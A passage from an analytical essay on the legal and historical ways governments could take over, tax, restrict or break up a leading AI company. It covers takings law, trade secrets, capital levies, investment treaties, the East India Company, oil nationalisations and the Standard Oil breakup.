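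Compensation normally equals the property's market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. If Congress bought all of a $1 trillion AI company, a founder with a tenth of the shares would receive $100 billion and could put it into land or an index fund. The government would own the company but would have borrowed or taxed $1 trillion to pay for it. Neither side would be richer or poorer on the day of the sale. The founder would lose control of the company, which might be the government's whole purpose, but the purchase would not reduce the founder's wealth.

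The timing of a government purchase matters because a market price includes only the profits that investors expect. A government that had bought Anthropic at its mid-2025 valuation would have captured most of the large rise since then for taxpayers. But it would have had to act before most people saw any need to, and it would have borne the loss if the company had failed. A government also cannot lower the price by threatening to take the company, because courts disregard any fall in value caused by the planned taking.

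Voting power is harder to price. The Class F share through which Anthropic's founders control most votes will never pay a dividend, so nobody can value it from its expected income. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), the Supreme Court repeated that courts may use another standard when market value is too difficult to find. A court might award the founders very little for the share because it pays nothing, or a great deal because control of such a large company is valuable.

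The government also doesn't have to pay for value that it created. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the Supreme Court let the government take a rancher's land without paying for the value added by his permits to graze cattle on neighboring federal land. If an AI company owed part of its price to export controls that kept chips from foreign rivals, the government could try the same argument. Courts have never ruled on a case like that, and the argument could apply to most companies, since most owe some of their value to public policy.

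European governments can sometimes pay less than market value for property they take. Britain nationalised its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977 and based compensation on share values from several years earlier. The former owners complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986) that a state carrying out economic reform may have good reason to pay less than the full market price.

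### Restricting what the owner can do

Most regulation lowers the value of somebody's property, and the government usually owes no compensation. The leading case is *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark, build an office tower of more than fifty storeys on top of it. The Supreme Court found no taking that required compensation. It considered how much the rule cost the owner, whether it upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembled a physical invasion or a general programme that shares out benefits and burdens. Penn Central could still earn a reasonable return from the station and could transfer its unused building rights to other sites.

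Owners tend to lose under this test. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, notes that they do better under fixed rules. One such rule requires compensation when a regulation leaves land with no economically valuable use. An AI company would rarely be in that position. If Congress banned the sale of one dangerous model, a court would probably compare the loss with everything the company still had, including its other models and data centres.

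A ban on a company's whole business would be a harder case. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, notes that the United States has long restricted exports of American software for national security. Companies have challenged those restrictions under parts of the Constitution other than the Takings Clause, so there is little case law on whether the government must pay for a ban or a forced sale.

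The rules on trade secrets matter more to AI companies, which keep most of their methods secret. *Monsanto* is the main authority. Pesticide makers had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their test data before they could sell a product, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. A 1978 law let the EPA use one company's data when it considered a competitor's application, and also let it publish much of the data. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, but the result depended on when Monsanto had submitted them:

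- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no right to rely on one.
- Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company had marked as trade secrets. If the EPA used or published those data, it might have to pay.
- After September 1978, companies knew that the EPA might share their data and chose to apply anyway, so there was no taking.

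A government that wanted to license powerful AI models could use this distinction by requiring companies to submit details of how they trained each model and warning them that it might later publish the details or share them with rivals. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, recommends being clear about this from the start, but notes that some scholars think a government can't make a company give up its property in exchange for a licence.

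Musser also recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation. A court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets only once, in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). That statute, a Massachusetts law on disclosing the ingredients of tobacco products, offered no compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

Elon Musk's xAI has made this kind of argument against a California law that requires AI developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that these disclosures threatened any real secret, and xAI has appealed. Patents may have less protection than trade secrets. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that a patent owner can't bring a takings claim when the government infringes the patent, although the owner can still sue for reasonable compensation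 under an ordinary statute.

### When a tax becomes a taking

The Supreme Court has long said that taxes are not takings, even though they take property without compensation. In *Brushaber v. Union Pacific* (1916), it left room for an exception when a tax is so arbitrary that it is really confiscation, but it has almost never found such a tax.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50% tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, would test that exception. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that calling this a tax makes no difference, because its aim is to give the government control. If the label were enough, he argues, a city could take over someone's house by demanding a one-time tax payable in rights to use the land. His argument is strongest against a levy that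 companies must pay in shares. If they could pay in cash and the rate were lower, the levy would look much more like an ordinary tax.

Somin thinks it is less clear that the law bars the government from bargaining for shares. It could offer subsidies in return for a stake, or threaten a company with regulation until it agreed. The Trump administration acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel this way. In June 2026, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted reports of early talks about shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic. When a government demands something in return for a building permit, the Supreme Court requires the demand to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. Courts haven't settled whether the same limit would apply to a licence to run an AI model.

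Another obstacle to taxing what people own is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. Two states with equal populations would therefore have to contribute the same amount to a tax on billionaires, say $10 billion each. If the billionaires in one state own $1 trillion and those in the other own $20 billion, the rates would be 1% and 50%, and no Congress would pass such a tax. Scholars disagree about whether a wealth tax counts as direct, and in *Moore v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether Congress can tax gains on assets the owner hasn't sold.

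The states can tax wealth without meeting this requirement, but their voters may not want them to. In November 2026 Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on most of what billionaires own, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). They also passed Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on business holdings, intellectual property and financial assets. Billionaires provided most of the $159 million behind it, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*). Many of the people who control AI companies live in California, so they now have a protection from such taxes that the federal Constitution does not provide. Voters could repeal Proposition 42 later.

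A government can collect a valid tax by selling the owner's property. In *Pung*, a Michigan family owed $2,241.93 in property tax. The county had assessed their home at $194,400 but auctioned it for $76,008. The Supreme Court held that the family was entitled only to what remained of the sale price after the debt, as long as the auction was fair. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (2026) objects that this lets governments pay far below market value. A founder who refused to pay a tax on shares in a private company could lose much more than the tax, because a forced sale of such shares might attract few bidders.

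### Changing charters and contracts

Control of an AI company depends on its charter, which a state can also change, but the Constitution limits this power. It forbids states from passing laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) the Supreme Court decided that a charter is a contract. New Hampshire had tried to turn the college into a public institution by adding trustees whom the state would choose. The Court ruled that the state couldn't alter the charter without the college's consent.

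Justice Joseph Story suggested that a state could get around the decision by reserving the right to change a charter when it granted one. A later change would then be part of the original bargain. The states did this. Delaware's corporation statute makes every later amendment to the statute part of each company's charter, and the state used this power in 2025 to make controlling shareholders of existing companies harder to sue.

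Delaware could probably use the same power to limit founders to one vote per share. The power has limits, since courts have held that a state may end a company's charter but may not keep its property, which still belongs to the shareholders. The greater difficulty is practical, because Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from companies that incorporate there. A founder with most of the votes could also move the company to Texas before the law took effect. Founders couldn't avoid a federal rule by moving their companies to another state, and the ban on impairing contracts doesn't apply to Congress.

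Courts also read government grants narrowly. In 1785 Massachusetts let a company build a toll bridge over the Charles River. In 1828 the state authorised a second bridge close by, which would later be free to cross. The first company argued that its charter implied a promise not to authorise a competing bridge. In *Charles River Bridge v. Warren Bridge* (1837), the Supreme Court declined to read an unstated promise into the charter. If a government licensed one company to build AGI, it could probably license a second unless the first licence clearly said otherwise.

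States can even override contracts between private parties if they have a good enough reason. During the Depression, Minnesota gave borrowers who had lost their homes and farms to foreclosure extra time to buy them back, provided they paid a reasonable rent in the meantime. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934). The Court stressed that there was an emergency, the law was temporary, and lenders still received some payment. A state with a severe power shortage might use the same reasoning to justify suspending part of an AI company's twenty-year electricity contract.

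Congress can go further and cancel terms in private contracts that interfere with its powers. Many American bonds once promised payment in gold or its equivalent, to protect lenders if the dollar lost value. In 1933 Congress cancelled these clauses, and the government then raised the price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. One holder of a railway bond demanded $38.10 for an interest payment of $22.50. In the gold-clause cases of 1935, the Court upheld the cancellation for private bonds because people can't use a contract to escape Congress's power over money. It said Congress had no right to break the same promise in the government's own bonds, but the bondholder who sued received nothing extra because he hadn't proved a loss.

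A leader that relied on supply contracts would be especially exposed. In 1917 the Omnia company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for the following year. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. Likewise, if the government requisitioned all the chips from a factory, it would have to pay the factory, but an AI company that had reserved those chips at a bargain price could lose the bargain without compensation.

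### When the government breaks its own promise

A government can also promise a company that it won't change the rules. One Congress can't stop the next from changing them, but the government may have to pay if the change breaks a contract.

During a banking crisis in the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the banks could count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital they were legally required to hold. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, which left some of the banks with too little capital to stay in business. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. One of the three banks in the case, Glendale Federal, eventually won about $381 million after some fourteen years of litigation.

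An AI company could ask for a similar contract, in which the government agreed to cover the company's losses from any future nationalisation or special tax. The promise would have to be explicit. Bostrom suggests that leaders could at least pledge informally not to confiscate an AGI company, but an American court would give such a pledge almost no weight.

### Investment treaties and arbitration

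More than 2,500 treaties protect foreign investments, which normally include shares. A state that signs one typically agrees to expropriate investors from the other country only for a public purpose, without discrimination and with full compensation. Investors can usually take a dispute to a panel of arbitrators instead of the state's own courts, and most countries have agreed to enforce the panel's awards.

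These treaties don't protect investors from their own government, so an American founder can't use one against the United States. Singapore's state investment fund GIC, which owns shares in Anthropic, might be able to bring a claim, because a trade agreement between the two countries includes this kind of arbitration. China, Japan, Britain and Germany have no such agreement with the United States.

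Some owners have tried to gain treaty protection by holding their business through a foreign company. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), arbitrators let a Lithuanian company bring a claim against Ukraine even though Ukrainians owned 99% of it. But American investment treaties commonly let the United States refuse protection to a foreign shell company that Americans own. Arbitrators may also reject a claim if the owner changed nationality too late. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and a panel dismissed its claim in 2015 as an abuse of the treaty.

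National security exceptions could matter even more. The 2012 US model investment treaty allows any measure that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, so the state largely judges for itself whether the exception applies. A government that seized an AGI company would almost certainly cite national security.

Investors in oil fields and mines often ask for a *stabilisation clause*, in which the state promises either to exempt the project from new laws or to compensate the investor for applying them. Arbitrators have disagreed about how far such clauses restrict the state. In a 1977 case against Libya, an arbitrator held that the clause made nationalisation unlawful and ordered Libya to restore the oil companies' rights. In *Aminoil v. Kuwait* (1982), the panel decided that a general clause in a sixty-year concession didn't rule out nationalisation with compensation.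 It thought a state could give up such an important power only expressly and for a limited time.

### Would Bostrom's devices work?

Bostrom draws partly on how oil and mining companies protect themselves in unstable countries. Those companies usually have a powerful home government that can threaten the country where they operate. An American AGI company that feared its own government would have no such protector, and its managers, most of its staff and many of its computers would be within reach of American courts.

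**Holding intellectual property overseas** would do little to protect it from the government. An American company could transfer its patents and model weights to a foreign subsidiary, but whoever controls the parent controls the subsidiary, so a government that took over the parent could order the subsidiary to return everything. American patents would give no protection either, because the government can use any of them and settle the compensation later. A copy of the weights on an American server would work just as well whoever owned it.

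The device would work better if independent foreigners held a controlling stake in the subsidiary before the seizure. In 1981, as France prepared to nationalise the bank Paribas, friendly investors took control of its Swiss subsidiary through a Geneva holding company, so the French state didn't get it. The US government could try to prevent this by restricting exports of model weights.

**Treaties** would protect foreign shareholders' money better than the company's independence. Under the 2012 U.S. model investment treaty, existing investments stay protected for ten years after a state ends the treaty. But arbitrators usually award damages, and American courts follow a new act of Congress even if it conflicts with an earlier treaty. A determined government could therefore seize the company at once and argue about compensation for years, though concern for its reputation with other investors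 might deter it.

**Data centres in other countries** are the strongest of these devices, because American officials can't enter a building in Norway or Japan without the local government's permission. But the US government could order the company's American managers to hand over data stored there. It could also stop shipments of new chips, and the data centre would soon lose much of its value as its hardware became obsolete. The company would also have to trust the foreign government, which could seize the building.

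Bostrom suggests **hardware that foreign states can jointly switch off**. Each country in a group would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to data centres in the United States, which would run only while they received enough messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not.

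Shutdown switches could deter a seizure, since the government would gain much less from computers that stopped working. But a shutdown would also destroy the owners' property, including the foreign investors' shares. The deterrent would work only if the government couldn't modify the hardware, even with physical possession, expert engineers and plenty of time. The government would probably treat foreign control over American data centres as a threat to national security, and it could ban the switches before anyone installed them.

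## What happened when governments took property?

Congress could lawfully take over an AI company if it paid the owners. Past cases offer some evidence on whether a government would do so, and whether this would spread the company's power more widely or simply move it to the government. Governments have subdued a company with its own army, seized foreigners' patents and oil fields, and taxed away part of every large fortune in a country at once.

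### A company with an army

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. In the eighteenth century the company began conquering territory. By the 1850s it ruled much of India and had an army of more than 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

Parliament brought the company under control in stages, helped by a charter that expired every twenty years. In 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to other British merchants but let the company keep its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. In 1833 it ended those too, and the company stopped trading but continued to govern India on the Crown's behalf. After Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. *An Act for the better Government of India* (1858) described the company as having held the territories only "in trust for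 Her Majesty".

The East India Company's shareholders kept their money. An 1833 law guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year, funded by Indian taxpayers, and let Parliament buy them out from April 1874 at £200 for every £100 of stock. Parliament gave notice of the buyout in March 1873, according to Hansard, the record of its proceedings. Shareholders could take the £200 or exchange their stock for government securities, as set out in an official notice in The Gazette. Someone who had held £100 of stock since 1834 would already have collected about £420 in dividends. The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* provided for the company's dissolution.

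Parliament took control of the East India Company without taking its owners' wealth. The people the company had ruled didn't gain power, because British officials governed India until 1947.

The case is encouraging for anyone who worries that an AI company could outgrow its government. The East India Company's army was in India, but its directors and most of its shareholders lived within Parliament's reach, as the leaders of American AI companies live within reach of Congress. But the East India Company also depended on Parliament for a new charter every twenty years and, in 1773, for a loan to avoid bankruptcy. A Delaware company has no expiry date, and a very profitable AI company wouldn't need a loan. Parliament also took 45 years to get from the first of these laws to the last transfer of power, far longer than most people expect an AI lead to last.

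### Patents seized from an enemy

Governments have acted much faster against foreigners. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917. By February 1919 Mitchell Palmer, the official in charge of enemy property, reported that he had taken over practically all the enemy property he knew about, worth more than $500 million. His office seized and auctioned the American business of the German drug company Bayer. Bayer recovered the American rights to its name only in 1994, when it paid $1 billion for the business that owned them.

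*Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) studied what happened to the German chemical patents. The United States confiscated more than 4,500 of them, and from 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed 727 to American companies. The licences were not exclusive, and according to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention*, any genuine American company could get one on equal terms in return for a royalty.

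Moser and Voena divided nearly 130,000 chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 narrow technical fields. In 336 of those fields, at least one American company had received a licence for a German patent. They found that patenting by American inventors rose by about 20% more in these fields than in the others.

Companies chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. To check, Moser and Voena looked at French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, and found no similar effect. Other tests suggested that the 20% figure was, if anything, too low.

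The strongest effects came eight or nine years after most of the licences. American companies had not learned enough from the patents alone to make the products. During a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried and failed to make a gout drug by following a confiscated German patent. The German company BASF had left important details out of its patent on the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, and American companies took nearly a decade to reproduce it.

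German companies quickly returned to the American market and were patenting there again in the 1920s. Baten, Bianchi and Moser later found that German inventors patented about 28% more in fields where the United States had licensed their work. The seizure spread technical ability to hundreds of American companies without ruining the German inventors.

This is the best evidence that a compulsory licence can disperse a technological lead, and AI might spread faster. A company that received a leading model's weights and had enough hardware could run the model almost immediately. The company might still need years to learn how to train the next model, for the same reason American chemists struggled with German patents.

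The comparison is much weaker politically, because German shareholders had no votes in the United States and the two countries were at war. The case is better evidence of what China might do to American patents during a conflict than of what Congress would do to an American company.

### Oil and the obsolescing bargain

Foreign investors have also lost a great deal of property in peacetime, most famously in the oil industry. The economist Raymond Vernon explained why in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), using what he called the obsolescing bargain. Before a company invests, the host government has to offer good terms, because the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has drilled wells and built pipelines, it can't take them away, so the government can demand more.

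Suppose an oil field will earn $3 billion a year and cost $0.5 billion a year to run, and investors need another $1 billion a year to recover the cost of building it. Before construction, the government can't ask for more than $1.5 billion a year, or they won't build. Once the field is built, the company is better off staying as long as it earns more than its running costs, so the government can take almost $2.5 billion a year.

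The government's position also depends on whether it can manage without the company. Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, but the British technicians left and the other large oil companies refused to buy Iranian oil. Production fell by more than 90%, and in 1953 Britain and the United States backed a coup against the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. By the 1970s, oil-producing countries had more trained engineers and many more potential buyers. Saudi Arabia bought all of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, in stages between 1973 and 1980.

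The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted 511 acts of expropriation by 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, which affected 1,535 foreign-owned companies. Most governments took only a few companies or industries and left other foreign investors alone. Expropriations peaked in the mid-1970s and had become rare by the mid-1980s.

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines oil nationalisations worldwide between 1960 and 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when weak political institutions put few limits on the people in power. According to VoxEU's *High Oil Prices and the Return of Resource Nationalism*, the pattern also holds within a single country over time, so it doesn't just reflect lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Libya.

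An earlier version, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (2008), explains why governments nationalise even though doing so is inefficient. When prices jump, both sides could gain if the company paid much higher taxes and kept running the field. But the company can't commit to paying them, and the government can't commit to leaving the company alone.

If AI followed this pattern, owners would face the greatest risk of seizure when their profits were highest. American courts and elections constrain the government more than courts and elections did in most countries that nationalised oil, so seizure should be less likely in the United States. AI companies that build data centres in countries with weak institutions have more reason to worry.

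### Does AI reverse the bargain?

A data centre, like an oil well, can't be moved by its owner. But oil in the ground stays valuable, whereas AI chips lose value quickly. A government that seized a data centre would need new chips within a few years, probably from suppliers in the United States or its allies.

Model weights are different again, because their owner can copy them to another country in hours. Threatening to seize them would therefore give a host government much less leverage than threatening to seize an oil field. But copying also makes seizure more attractive in one way, because the government would get a perfect working copy. Unlike with an oil field, both the government and the company would then have the model if the company had another copy elsewhere.

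Kobrin tested Vernon's idea in manufacturing in 1987 and found that companies there did not steadily lose bargaining power the way mining and oil companies did. Technology keeps changing in many manufacturing industries, so a host country that took over a factory would lose access to the next improvement. An AI company that releases a better model every few months has the same protection.

That protection depends on the government needing the company's staff. If AI could do the research by itself, a government that held the weights and enough computers could produce the next model without them. Seizing an AI company would then be much more like seizing an oil field, and the company's bargaining position would weaken just as its technology became most valuable.

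Moving abroad also protects a company much better against a small host country than against its own government, which can reach most of the company's staff and computers.

Oil nationalisations moved wealth and control from a handful of Western companies to governments, several of which answered to a single family or party. Ordinary citizens sometimes benefited through public spending and low taxes, but they rarely gained a say over the oil.

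### Taxing every fortune once

A government can also take part of everybody's wealth through a *capital levy*, a one-time tax on what people own. In theory this tax is efficient because people can't avoid it if they don't see it coming, and they have no reason to save less afterwards if they believe it won't happen again.

Eichengreen (1989), in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice*, found that capital levies seldom work as intended. Property owners resist the tax, and while democracies debate it, owners move their money abroad and the emergency that justified the levy recedes. Eichengreen concluded that levies had succeeded only in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where an occupying power suppressed important parts of the democratic process. The IMF's *Once And For All* (2013) repeated this conclusion when some economists proposed levies to reduce public debt after the financial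 crisis.

Levies after the First World War mostly fit his account. Wealthy people in Germany and Austria moved a lot of money abroad, and Hungary soon repealed its levy after landowners and small farmers opposed it. Czechoslovakia collected only about half of what it expected, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain policy questions.

Japan's levy was much harsher. The Imperial Diet's *The Capital Levy Law* (1946) taxed wealth above 100,000 yen at rates that rose from 25% to 90% on anything above 15 million yen. Someone with 20 million yen owed about 16.6 million. The law passed in November 1946 but taxed what people had owned on 3 March, so they couldn't avoid it by giving property away after hearing about it. Most gifts made since mid-November 1945 also counted as the giver's property.

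Moriguchi and Saez (2005) report in *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1885-2002* that about 13% of Japanese households owed the postwar property tax, and that the richest 5,000 lost more than 70% of their property to it. But they think the war did more than the occupation's reforms to reduce the incomes of the rich. The wartime government had already raised taxes and capped dividends, bombing destroyed buildings and factories, and inflation wiped out savings. Between 1937 and 1948, the estates of the richest 0.01% of people who died shrank to about a hundredth of their former size.

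The fortunes did not return, even though Japan's economy then grew extremely fast. Moriguchi and Saez attribute this to permanent changes, including income tax rates of around 60% on the very highest earners until the 1980s, steep taxes on inheritances and gifts, and a law that made families divide estates among the children instead of leaving everything to the eldest son.

Without changes like these, the effect of a levy may not last. If a levy took half of a holder's wealth and the rest then grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the holder would regain their old share in about seven years. With the same growth advantage, recovering from Japan's 83% tax on a fortune of 20 million yen would take only about 18 years.

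Brassac (2026), in *Taxing Wealth & Enrichment*, objects that Eichengreen's survey left out nearly all the European levies after the Second World War, some of which raised a lot of money.

| Levy | Tax rate | Size compared with a year's national income |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1952 | 50% | About 60% |
| Belgium, 1945 | 5% | 21% |
| Netherlands, 1946–47 | 90% on wartime gains that owners couldn't show were legitimate, other rates on the rest | About 15% |
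| France, 1945 | Up to 20% on wealth and 100% on wartime gains | About 12% |

These governments mostly taxed what people had owned at an earlier date, and controls on moving money abroad made the tax hard to escape. After years of occupation, many voters also suspected that anyone who was still rich had collaborated or traded on the black market.

The West German levy dispersed less wealth than its 50% rate suggests. Owners could pay in quarterly instalments until 1979, so the tax took less than 2% of their assessed wealth a year, before interest. Because the economy was growing fast, many could pay out of their income and keep the assets.

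The French levy is the closest precedent for taxing the gains from an AI lead, because it taxed people's wartime gains in wealth as well as what they owned. Despite a top rate of 100%, it collected only about 9% of declared gains because the law allowed so many deductions. Brassac thinks a good deal of wartime profit escaped the tax completely. Inflation of about 50% a year then reduced the real value of the payments, which came to little more than 3% of national income instead of 12%.

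French companies could pay the tax in shares, and did so for a little more than half of what they owed. The state created an investment company to hold the shares, so a tax like the one Sanders proposes for AI companies would not be completely new. But France taxed companies at 5%, and Sanders proposes 50%.

The largest AI fortunes would be easier to value than most of the property that these governments taxed, because they would consist mainly of listed shares, but taxing them without delay would be harder. The European governments acted just after a war, with capital controls already in place, and property owners in Japan could not vote against the occupation. A democracy in peacetime would probably debate an AI levy for years.

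### What became of the families

Taking property from rich people doesn't necessarily make their children or grandchildren ordinary. Two studies have followed families who lost most of their wealth in a revolution or a war.

Before the American Civil War, enslaved people made up roughly half of the South's recorded wealth. Emancipation freed about four million people, and nearly all their owners received no compensation. (Britain, by contrast, had paid slave owners £20 million in the 1830s, about 40% of a year's government spending.) Southern landowners generally kept their land.

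Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different shares of that wealth in slaves. By 1870 the households that had held more of their wealth in slaves were substantially poorer than the others. But their sons had almost entirely caught up with the sons of the other households by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

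Family connections may explain much of this recovery. The sons often married into other former slaveholding families, while inherited skills and business ability seem to have mattered less. The census stopped asking Americans for their total wealth after 1870, so the evidence on later generations comes from other measures, such as occupation and education. The comparison is with families who had been just as rich, so it shows that the additional loss faded, but not that the grandsons were as rich as their grandfathers had been.

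The Chinese Communist Party took land from landlords after winning the civil war in 1949. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, it closed schools and persecuted people from formerly rich families. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) used old land records, modern surveys and census data to study how these families fared. The revolutions made people more equal for a time. But almost half a century later, people whose grandparents had belonged to the old elite earned 16% more than others and had over 11% more years of schooling.

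Alesina and colleagues found that parents had passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that kinship networks had survived. But the grandchildren's 16% income advantage was much smaller than the gap between a landlord and a tenant, and they didn't own the land or run the villages. The Party had taken that control and kept it, so the revolutions replaced one concentration of power with a larger one.

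If the same thing happened to the owners of AI companies, their grandchildren might well be comfortable without controlling anything. But the families in both studies recovered in an economy that still paid people for their work. If AI did nearly all the work, skills and schooling would be worth much less, and a family that lost its shares might have no way to earn them back. The losses could then last far longer than they did in China or the American South, and owners who understood this would have more reason to resist expropriation.

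### Fortunes that governments left alone

Historians wrote about most of these cases because a government took something. Fortunes that governments could have taken but didn't are much harder to count. In Britain, the Labour Party campaigned for a capital levy in the early 1920s but didn't introduce one when it formed a government in 1924. A list of capital levies would leave this case out, although it is just as relevant to whether governments take back great private gains.

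Guriev and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because their data also cover the years when governments left oil companies alone. There is no similar dataset for founders' shares, trusts or technology companies. In the United States, the best-known federal takeovers of large companies have mostly involved businesses in trouble, such as the bankrupt railways that became Conrail in 1976 or the insurer AIG in 2008. They are weak evidence of how Congress would treat the most profitable company in the country.

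Some fortunes have lasted for centuries without a government taking most of them. The Grosvenor family acquired farmland outside London through a marriage in 1677. That land became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family still owns a large part of both. The Grosvenors are also a misleading example, because people forget the families who didn't stay rich. A fair test would take all the great fortunes of one year, such as 1900, and count how many survived, how many were lost to governments, and how many were lost to bad investments, careless heirs, or other causes.

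## Have antitrust breakups dispersed economic power?

A government can limit a company's power without taking its property, either by using antitrust law to stop it from shutting out rivals or by asking a court to split it up. A breakup usually leaves the owners with the same assets, divided among several companies, so it could make an industry more competitive without making the owners less rich.

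### What American antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price fixing. It also bans monopolising a market, but not simply having a monopoly. The government must prove that a company has the power to raise prices or exclude competitors, and that it gained or kept this power by shutting rivals out. A company that wins a market through what Judge Learned Hand called "superior skill, foresight, and industry" has done nothing illegal. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that such a company may even charge monopoly prices. The Clayton Act of 1914 bans mergers that may substantially reduce competition.

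According to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019), Americans have always worried about the political dangers of very large companies as well as their prices, but policymakers didn't want to punish companies that had grown by innovating. An AI company with 90% of its market would therefore break no antitrust rule if it won that share only because customers preferred its model, but it might break one if it paid the main cloud companies not to offer rival models.

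A court can impose a *structural remedy*, which breaks up the company or makes it sell part of its business, or a *conduct remedy*, which leaves the company whole but regulates its conduct. Conduct remedies include bans on exclusive contracts and orders to license patents.

Breakups of companies that grew on their own are very rare. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, reviewed 336 civil cases that the American government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. Courts ordered divestiture or dissolution in 63 of them. Of these, 43 involved companies that had coordinated prices or divided up a market, and the remedy was sometimes just to close a trade association. Another 17 involved mergers. Only three broke up a single company that had neither conspired with others nor grown mainly by merger, though Crandall adds United Shoe, which had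 to give up some assets 15 years after the first judgment.

The best-known cases have taken between four and a half and nine years.

| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Split into 34 companies, 1911 | 5 years |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Split into eight companies, January 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Conduct remedy, November 2002 | 4½ years |
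| Google search | October 2020 | Conduct remedy, September 2025 | 5 years, with appeals continuing |

A judge ordered a breakup of Microsoft in June 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. Some cases never reach a remedy. The government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolising the computer industry and dropped the case in 1982. By then, Crandall notes, IBM no longer sold any product it had offered in 1969.

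### Who owned Standard Oil afterwards

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once had about 90% of American refining capacity. In May 1911 the Supreme Court gave it six months to dissolve, and it became 34 companies, including the ancestors of Exxon and Chevron. The parent company distributed its shares in the other companies to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he received about a quarter of its shares in each one.

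Rockefeller was worth about $300 million when the Court ruled against Standard Oil and more than $900 million by the end of 1913, a growth rate of more than 50% a year, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. Theodore Roosevelt, whose administration had brought the case, joked that Wall Street must be praying for "another dissolution". ABA Journal's *May 15, 1911* concludes that the breakup did little for competition but made Rockefeller and his associates much richer.

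The breakup may not have caused the whole increase. Demand was booming, and the price of gasoline nearly doubled between October 1911 and January 1913. Rockefeller had also refused to list the company on the stock exchange or publish annual reports, so investors may have undervalued it until the parts began trading. The Cato Institute cites a study that tested these and other explanations and found no evidence for any of them. Whatever the cause, the breakup didn't make Rockefeller poorer.

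The family also kept some power over the new companies. In 1929 Rockefeller's son, whose side held about 15% of Standard Oil of Indiana, persuaded enough other shareholders to remove its chairman.

Owners can keep even more control after a breakup when the company has only a few of them. In 1912 three meat companies, Swift, Armour and Morris, dissolved a fourth that they jointly owned and divided its plants according to their shareholdings. *Trust Dissolution*, an early book on these cases, found no evidence of material change. Swift's profits in each of the next three years were much higher than in any earlier year.

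But Standard Oil's successors did start making their own decisions. William Burton, a chemist at the Indiana company, had developed a refining process that more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel of oil. Headquarters thought it "foolhardy" to build the equipment at full scale, and Burton got permission only after the Indiana company became independent. The other successors copied the process, and competitors could license it.

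### Opening Bell's patents

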